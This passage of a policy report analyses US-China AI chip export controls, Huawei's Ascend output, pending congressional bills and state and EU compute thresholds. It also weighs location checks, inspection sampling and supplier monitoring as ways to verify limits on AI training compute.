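| February to April 2025 | Allowed the H20, then required a licence | Let companies buy | $4.6 billion in the quarter |
| August to October 2025 | Offered licences for the H20 | Discouraged purchases | About $50 million in the quarter |
| May to July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Restricted imports | Under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
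| August to October 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Let in limited numbers | $2.4 billion in the quarter |
| From mid-November 2026 | Still reviewed applications case by case | Still withheld approval for large imports | None planned |

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports the figure for May to July and Nvidia's remark that the licences had attracted little interest.

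AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, even though technology firms on the mainland wanted them. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

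The count of 600,000 chips comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported selling to China since May. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the count is too high. If the count is right, Beijing is keeping out chips with two-thirds of the combined arithmetic speed and about three-quarters of the combined memory bandwidth of all the chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

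Prices also point to a shortage. A Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) for each of two H200 cards in October, and a quote for an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting 250,000 yuan or more for a 950DT in September. At that price, buyers were paying about as much per unit of arithmetic as the university paid for its H200s. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed before prices rose, Huawei's chip would have been clearly cheaper.

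### Does denial pay for China's chip industry?

Huang argued for years that American companies should not give up the Chinese market. The usual argument for his view is that each chip Washington blocks leaves Huawei a customer, and so more money and experience to improve. Supporters of export controls reply that compute is most valuable now, while the leading developers are pulling ahead, so a Chinese industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to matter much. Scissors and Wong (2026) side with the supporters in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, writing that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

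A guaranteed market does little to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so another customer adds little to its output. Its compute output roughly tripled in 2025, when Nvidia still shipped 2.2 million chips in China, but will rise by only about half in 2026, with Nvidia almost gone. Growth is slowing because Huawei's stocks of foreign dies and memory are shrinking.

A captive market raises Huawei's income. If the lack of competition lets it charge 30% more, higher prices would account for about $2.8 billion of the $12 billion it expects from AI processors in 2026. That is more than a third of what it spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Some of the extra money goes to smugglers and brokers, who charge Chinese chip companies several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

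The learning argument is stronger for software and tools. Engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's software work and report its faults. But until November 2026, the best-funded Chinese companies could avoid much of that work by renting Nvidia chips abroad, so the new rental rule may push them towards Huawei more than the earlier bans on chip sales did. Chinese toolmakers also have a much larger share of domestic spending than in 2022, probably partly because of the controls.

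Beijing's conduct weakens the case for selling chips to China more than any of these figures do. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, says that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. If so, Washington can't take customers from Huawei by selling H200s, because Beijing decides how many come in. It has let in enough to help a few leading companies but too few to threaten Huawei's orders.

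Supporters of selling could answer that Washington taught Beijing to behave this way. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but the sudden halt in H20 sales in April 2025 gave Chinese officials a fresh reason to distrust American supply. Nobody can know what Beijing would have done without the controls. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 probably combined the drawbacks of both policies, since they reminded Beijing of the risk of relying on American chips and still let some chips through.

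Beijing's refusals also weaken part of the case for denial. Chinese companies are short of compute in late 2026 partly because their own government has kept out chips that Washington was willing to license. The controls can explain the lack of Blackwells in China, but not fully the lack of H200s.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. If China bought a fifth of Nvidia's compute each year from 2026 to 2028, roughly its share before the controls, it would receive about 34 million H100e. Chinese makers will probably produce about three million in those years, so full denial would withhold around 30 million, before counting smuggled and rented chips. Suppose denial also puts the Chinese industry a year ahead of where it would otherwise be. If Chinese output grows 2.8-fold a year, the pace expected for Huawei between 2026 and 2028, that head start would add only about two million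 H100e by the end of 2028 and would not total 30 million until about 2032.

On these assumptions, denial clearly leaves China with less compute this decade but might leave it with more in the next. Someone who expects AI's decisive years to come before 2030 should therefore favour denial, while someone who expects a long contest has more reason to worry about what Chinese chipmakers learn. Evidence since 2025 supports the short-term effect fairly well. The evidence on learning is much weaker, because a year's head start is a guess and no study has separated the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's subsidies.

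### Three bills attached to the defence bill

In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing stricter export controls but had not yet enacted them. Three bills were due to go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). This was the first time he had signalled support for the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

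| Bill | What it would do | What already applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for chips this fast |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software |
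| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to align their rules | American, Dutch and Japanese controls on the more advanced machines |

The AI Overwatch Act would change who can lift the Blackwell ban more than what the ban covers. BIS can now relax its policy by itself, as it did for the H200 in January, but under the act it could not do so for 18 months unless Congress changed the law. Before licensing slower chips, the Commerce Department would also have to certify, among other things, that the exports would not reduce American supply, take up foundry capacity or give unauthorised users remote access, according to a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

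The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, since a seller who can see where a chip is can notice when it goes missing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March by 42 votes to 0. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google told Congress in September that even the impression of government control would make foreign buyers trust American technology less, according to Roll Call.

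Under the MATCH Act, if an allied government did not adopt matching controls in time, Washington would apply its own rules to that country's toolmakers. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects to earn about 20% of this year's revenue in China. Washington has strong leverage over ASML, which could not easily build its machines without light sources from Cymer, its American subsidiary. During the negotiations, lawmakers replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission, so the effect would depend on how often BIS granted it.

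A 150-day wait would be less than half as long as the gap between the American tool rules of 2022 and the Dutch ones, but it would still give Chinese fabs time to prepare. At their average rate of purchases from 2021 to 2024, they could import about 18 more DUV machines in 150 days, almost as many as Aishengna plans to make in all of 2027. They could also stock up on laser chambers and other spare parts, and they have known about the bill for months.

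Beijing has opposed all three bills since at least July, when a spokesman for its Washington embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bigger obstacle may be lobbying in Washington. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop Banks's earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence package. This time, leaders in both chambers and the Banking Committee's senior members from both parties support the measures.

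### Is eighteen months long or short?

If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the Blackwell bar would last until at least the end of June 2028. That is a long time in the life of a chip. By then Blackwell would be more than three years old, and Nvidia plans to ship Feynman, which is two generations newer, in 2028.

The ban would be short compared with the time China needs to replace what it can't buy. By mid-2028, a Chinese company could have a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s that uses Chinese memory, but probably not one equivalent to a million. China's HBM supply would still be a year or more from parity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first chip with about the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, a few months after the ban could end. If Washington then allowed sales of Blackwell chips, they would compete with Huawei's new chip at its launch, provided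 Beijing let them in.

Even 18 months of export controls could keep a lot of compute from China, because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. On Epoch AI's figures, the company will make about 90 million H100e between January 2027 and June 2028. If China could otherwise have bought a twentieth of that, the controls would deny it about 4.5 million H100e, five times Huawei's output in 2026. Beijing might have refused the chips anyway, as it refused most of the H200s. But Blackwells are much faster than anything Huawei can make, so refusing them would hurt Chinese companies far more.

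A temporary ban suits finished chips better than chipmaking machines. A chip ban hurts a country within months, and the country can make up some of the shortage when sales resume. A machine affects output only after workers install and adjust it, but it can then print chips for many years. If Washington allowed tool sales for 18 months, Chinese fabs could buy nearly 70 DUV machines at their earlier pace and still be using them well into the 2030s.

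## What oversight based on compute can still reach

Export controls slow Huawei down, but they don't show anyone outside China where its chips go. That is a problem for oversight, which depends on knowing how much compute a developer has used. A regulator who doubts the developer's figure usually has to get other evidence from the company that sold or rented out the chips.

### Thresholds and reporting duties

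The EU, California and New York treat the number of operations used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as amended in March 2026. Anyone who has trained a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every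 three months, of any risk assessments of their internal use of these models.

New York opened its AI safety registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and its amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law. These state laws could lose force if Congress adopts a proposal described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

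MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the first version of New York's law covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million. The final version follows California's definition, which has no cost test, so a developer can't escape the law by using cheap or subsidised chips.

These laws apply to developers who offer their models in the state or the EU, regardless of who made the chips. A Chinese company that trains on Ascends and offers its model in New York has the same duties as an American one, but New York would have trouble checking the company's compute figures. If the company had used an American cloud, officials could compare its figure with the cloud company's records or with Nvidia's sales. If it used Ascends in Inner Mongolia, the only records would belong to companies that New York can't compel to produce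 them. A developer that never offers its model in New York doesn't have to report to the state.

### How location checks work

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes this round trip within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

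Network delays can make a chip look further from the server that checks its location than it is, but not nearer. A smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Singapore must therefore extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a computer near the server, which is difficult if the designer has protected the key well. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The seller then knows only that the chip is missing, so the check deters smuggling mainly if the seller refuses the next order from a buyer whose chips go missing.

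The method needs the chip designer's help, because the designer puts the key in the chip and keeps the list of genuine keys. Nvidia can do this for its own products. Huawei could do it for its Ascend chips, but the answers would go to Huawei.

### What a run of 10^26 operations needs

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = operations / (seconds × rated speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it reaches 35% of that, a run of 10^26 operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 33,000 H100e. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, with an Ascend 950 counted as half an H100.

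| Operations | Where the figure comes from | H100e for 100 days | Ascend 950s at equal utilisation | Share of Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in a proposed treaty | 330 | 670 | 0.04% |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,300 | 6,700 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 33,000 | 67,000 | 4% |
| 10^27 | Ten times the state threshold | 330,000 | 670,000 | 38% |

The treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

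Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but it is enough to build a cluster for a 10^26 FLOP training run every two weeks. Nvidia makes enough for one such cluster in about 13 hours. This gap is decisive in a race to build the most compute, but regulatory thresholds are fixed amounts, so any supplier that can reach them matters to a regulator. A single Huawei SuperPoD with all 8,192 chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about 82 days.

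The calculation may also overstate the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and developers now do much of their training in 8 bits. The bill text published by the New York State Senate counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing them by size. A developer who trained entirely in 8 bits could therefore reach the threshold with about half as many chips.

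### DeepSeek's order

The largest known order for Huawei's chips would be enough in theory. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs (about 80,000 H100e) in a data centre it is building. 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order, because it has other customers and a shortage of memory and other parts limits it to several hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026.

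Software could also waste much of the cluster's rated speed, as DeepSeek's failed training run on older Ascends suggests. Huawei has had more success, reporting in 2025 that it had trained a very large model of its own on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% of their rated speed, close to the 35% assumed here. But the figure is Huawei's own, and the cluster was less than a tenth of the size needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

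DeepSeek also wants the chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and TechNode reports that it has no current plans to train on them. *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end compute was limiting the service it could offer on its 4-Pro model, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in volume. The next table shows how long a 10^26-operation training run would take on all 160,000 chips, or on a fifth of them if the rest served users.

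| Utilisation | All 160,000 chips | A fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 42 days | 209 days |
| 17.5% | 84 days | 418 days |
| 10% | 146 days | 2 years |

At the lower utilisations, DeepSeek would have to stop serving many of its users to finish a 10^26 run in a reasonable time. It probably won't do so while it can still train on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips but rely more on Chinese chips to run them.

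A regulator can't rely on that intention, however, because the same chips can both train models and run them. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model, so a cluster that DeepSeek bought to answer users' questions could do this part of training well.

### Split ownership and better algorithms

Most of Huawei's customers have far fewer chips than DeepSeek plans to buy. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its name for systems that link many chips, to more than 370 customers, an average of fewer than three each. Huawei did not give their size, but if each had 384 of the older 910C chips, the average customer would have about 830 H100e, a fortieth of what a 10^26 training run would need to finish in 100 days.

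Split ownership therefore makes large runs on Ascends much less likely than Huawei's total output implies. But the biggest buyers own more chips than the average, and the Chinese government could ask several owners to pool theirs. Even if only a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output went to training and the chips reached half the utilisation assumed for H100s, the remaining 88,000 H100e would be enough for two 10^26 clusters if their owners combined them.

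Split ownership also offers little protection against smaller runs. Two of those 384-chip systems could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the proposed treaty's limit, in under two months at 35% utilisation. Enforcing that limit would mean monitoring hundreds of Chinese companies.

Better algorithms make the thresholds less reliable. According to published estimates, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. One SuperPoD could then train it in about three months, and neither California nor New York would count it as a frontier model. It would only just exceed the EU's lower threshold.

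Legislators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the rules would then cover many more developers, most of them training models well behind the best. Officials would also have to track smaller clusters, which Huawei's customers are more likely to own. New York's revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off small companies, but also off well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

### Huawei computing for foreign customers

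Developers outside China can now rent Ascend chips through the cloud. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to foreign customers on 30 November, two months after it became available in China. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 40 days would take about 167,000 chips at 35% utilisation, slightly more than DeepSeek's entire order.

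Another project, described in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), processes foreign customers' data at a cluster in Shantou, on China's south coast, beside an undersea cable landing station. Customers send their data to China and get the model's output back, which the project's promoters call exporting tokens. The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), which would buy at most 4,000 chips, or 2,000 H100e, at the 250,000 yuan Huawei was quoting for a 950DT in September. That is enough to run models for many users, but a 10^26 FLOP training run would take more than four years.

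Huawei has also considered placing chips abroad. It explored Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. In June, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported that it was also considering Latin America, and in July, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reported plans for South Korea. But by September Huawei had shelved its global chip rollout because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Renting out computing time suits a company short of chips, since it can move them back to Chinese customers at any time.

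For now, Huawei's foreign cloud service offers a way around an American-led regime mainly to companies that want to run models or train small ones. A developer in a third country could turn to Huawei if Washington had refused it Nvidia chips or if it did not want to identify itself to an American cloud company. The American rule on remote access would not stop it, because that rule covers Chinese companies renting chips under American control abroad, not foreign companies renting Chinese chips.

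Washington has one legal tool that reaches these customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export law, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. The warning could deter a Brazilian bank that also does business in New York, but it would be much less likely to deter a state-owned laboratory with no American business, the kind of customer a regulator would most want to know about.

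### Warning time

A government that wanted to make AI chips outside an agreement would have a hard time hiding a new factory. An advanced fab is a very large building, uses as much power as a town and needs machines from a few well-known suppliers. Recent fabs have taken at least three and a half years to reach volume production. If China broke ground on a fab in January 2027, other governments could see the building on satellite images within months, and the fab's first chips would probably reach data centres in late 2030 or later.

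There would be much less warning if an existing fab changed what it made. Suppose SMIC moved 10,000 wafers a month from phone processors to Ascend 950s. With 50 good dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a fifth of packages failing, it would produce about 100,000 H100e a month, enough for three 10^26 clusters. The chips would begin to arrive after about five months, and the fab would look the same from outside, so inspectors who counted only new buildings would miss the change. Huawei could not reach that rate at once, because it would need far more memory than it can get now, probably of the slower kind.

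Outsiders are also better at finding factories than at judging their output. Patel and colleagues identified new chip factories that they believe Huawei owns, but published estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips remain guesses. A single machine is easier to hide than a factory, and China's prototype EUV machine stayed secret for most of 2025.

Existing chips would provide no warning, because each side would already have them installed when an agreement began. Huawei's share of these chips is about two million H100e and the American companies' share is nearly 50 million, according to the earlier figures. A developer could do a 10^26 run with less than 2% of the Huawei chips or 0.07% of the American ones. Each side could also secretly stockpile chips during the negotiations, as Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 ban.

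Hidden chip stocks would shrink over time if nobody could add to them. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, a secret store of 40,000 H100e would, after two years, be too small to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. The owner could still run the remaining chips for longer, and better algorithms would let the owner do more with them.

### Verifying an international limit

The treaty proposal is designed for parties that are unlikely to trust one another, so it relies on inspection. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100e into a monitored facility. That threshold equals 32 Ascend 950s, or half a Huawei rack.

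Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and that developers keep records of their training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the recorded training to see whether the results matched. A developer could not easily invent records for a run that never happened, because the repeated steps would come out differently.

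The method needs surprisingly few inspections if the list of chips is complete. If a share *f* of all chips has taken part in a forbidden run, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chips reveals it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

A 10^26 run would use about 1.7% of a stock of two million H100e, and inspectors would need to check about 180 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it. In the American stock of 50 million, the same run would use 0.07%, and inspectors would need to check about 4,500. Both estimates treat every chip as one H100e and assume that a single chip's record is enough to identify a forbidden run.

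Inspectors who sample chips from a registry cannot find chips that the maker left out of its sales records, however many registered chips they check. Verification therefore depends more on the makers' records than on the inspections, and Western inspectors have the least reason to trust Huawei's.

Critics raise several other objections:

- **Secrecy.** Inspectors could steal a company's model or learn about military work. Supporters reply that a fingerprint does not reveal the model, and that both sides could jointly build the computers that repeat the training. Nobody has tested such an arrangement between rival states.
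- **Older chips.** Today's chips do not save trustworthy fingerprints. Inspectors could watch the buildings and the network cables instead, since training on many chips involves much more traffic between them than running a model does. Reinforcement learning makes that difference smaller.
- **Hidden data centres.** A 10^26 cluster draws roughly 50 megawatts, and more if it uses Ascends, so supporters expect intelligence agencies to notice it. They would probably notice the building, but many ordinary data centres use that much power.

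These replies are strongest for clusters of tens of thousands of chips and weakest near the treaty's limit, because a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary office building.

### Tracking from every allied supplier

The quickest way to strengthen oversight would be to require every allied chip company to track the chips it sells. Nvidia has begun doing this itself with tracking software that was optional at first and is set to become compulsory for smaller foreign cloud companies. The Chip Security Act would make such tracking a legal requirement.

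A voluntary scheme like Nvidia's has gaps because the company decides which customers must take part, earns money from the customers it watches, and can change the policy when sales fall. Buyers who dislike tracking could also turn to AMD. A rule for all American designers would remove that option, and TSMC, which makes their leading chips, could help enforce it. Washington could forbid TSMC to produce an advanced AI chip unless the designer had included a way to locate it.

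The industry objects that tracking makes foreign buyers trust American chips less. That objection is weaker while Huawei has no chips to spare, and it has just shelved its foreign rollout. Huawei's chips also have far fewer users than American ones, with 5,270 developers active each month according to AsiaOne. The objection will be stronger around the end of the decade, when China may have chips to export. Governments that want tracking therefore have good reason to introduce it before then, so that buyers are already used to it.

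Even a complete allied scheme would not cover any of Huawei's Ascend chips. It would help most with Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, on which they still do most of their training.

### Watching memory and toolmakers

Regulators could instead watch the companies that supply the chipmakers. Each type of AI chip uses a known number of HBM stacks. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported their sales, regulators could estimate how many chips the buyers should have made and compare that with the number on a registry. A large gap would suggest that some chips or stacks had gone missing.

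The check would also reveal something about China, because Huawei still needs foreign memory for many of its chips. But it would miss CXMT's production and any chip that doesn't use HBM. The main chip without HBM is the 950PR, which is expected to make up about half of Ascends in 2026. It probably uses something close to phone memory, which makers produce in such large quantities that nobody could trace the small share used with AI processors.

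Toolmakers can provide some information about chip production in China. ASML's engineers service some of the machines that print SMIC's advanced chips, so the company knows roughly where the machines are and how heavily they are used. This information gives an upper limit on the number of wafers China can print, but it does not show whether the wafers carry phone processors or AI chips. The limit should hold until Chinese lithography machines can replace ASML's, probably in the 2030s.

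Stricter export controls would weaken this kind of monitoring. If Washington used the MATCH Act to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, SMIC's output would eventually fall, but ASML's staff would no longer visit its fabs. Chinese fabs would turn to independent engineers and Chinese machines, neither of which would provide information to anyone abroad. Congress is debating the bill as a way to slow China down, but supporters of oversight should also consider this loss of information.

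### Bringing Chinese makers in

Only an agreement with Beijing could cover Huawei's Ascend chips directly. It would involve few companies, mainly Huawei and SMIC, and Beijing has the power to make them take part, as its control over H200 imports shows.

Beijing has much less reason to agree. Foreign inspectors would learn about its most important industrial project, and American rules push Chinese companies towards domestic alternatives. According to ServerNews, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. China would also insist on inspecting American data centres, which hold about 25 times as much compute.

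Washington could offer foreign memory in return, licensing HBM to Huawei on the condition that each stack went into a registered chip. But Huawei could then put the foreign stacks in registered chips and CXMT's in unregistered ones, so the agreement would have to include CXMT as well. Supporters of export controls would also object that the offer would end the shortage that limits Huawei most. A registry would have to be very reliable to justify ending that shortage.

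Beijing would also have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) once China makes enough of its own, perhaps by 2029 or 2030. Washington could still offer faster chips and better machines, but Congress is trying to make both harder to sell.
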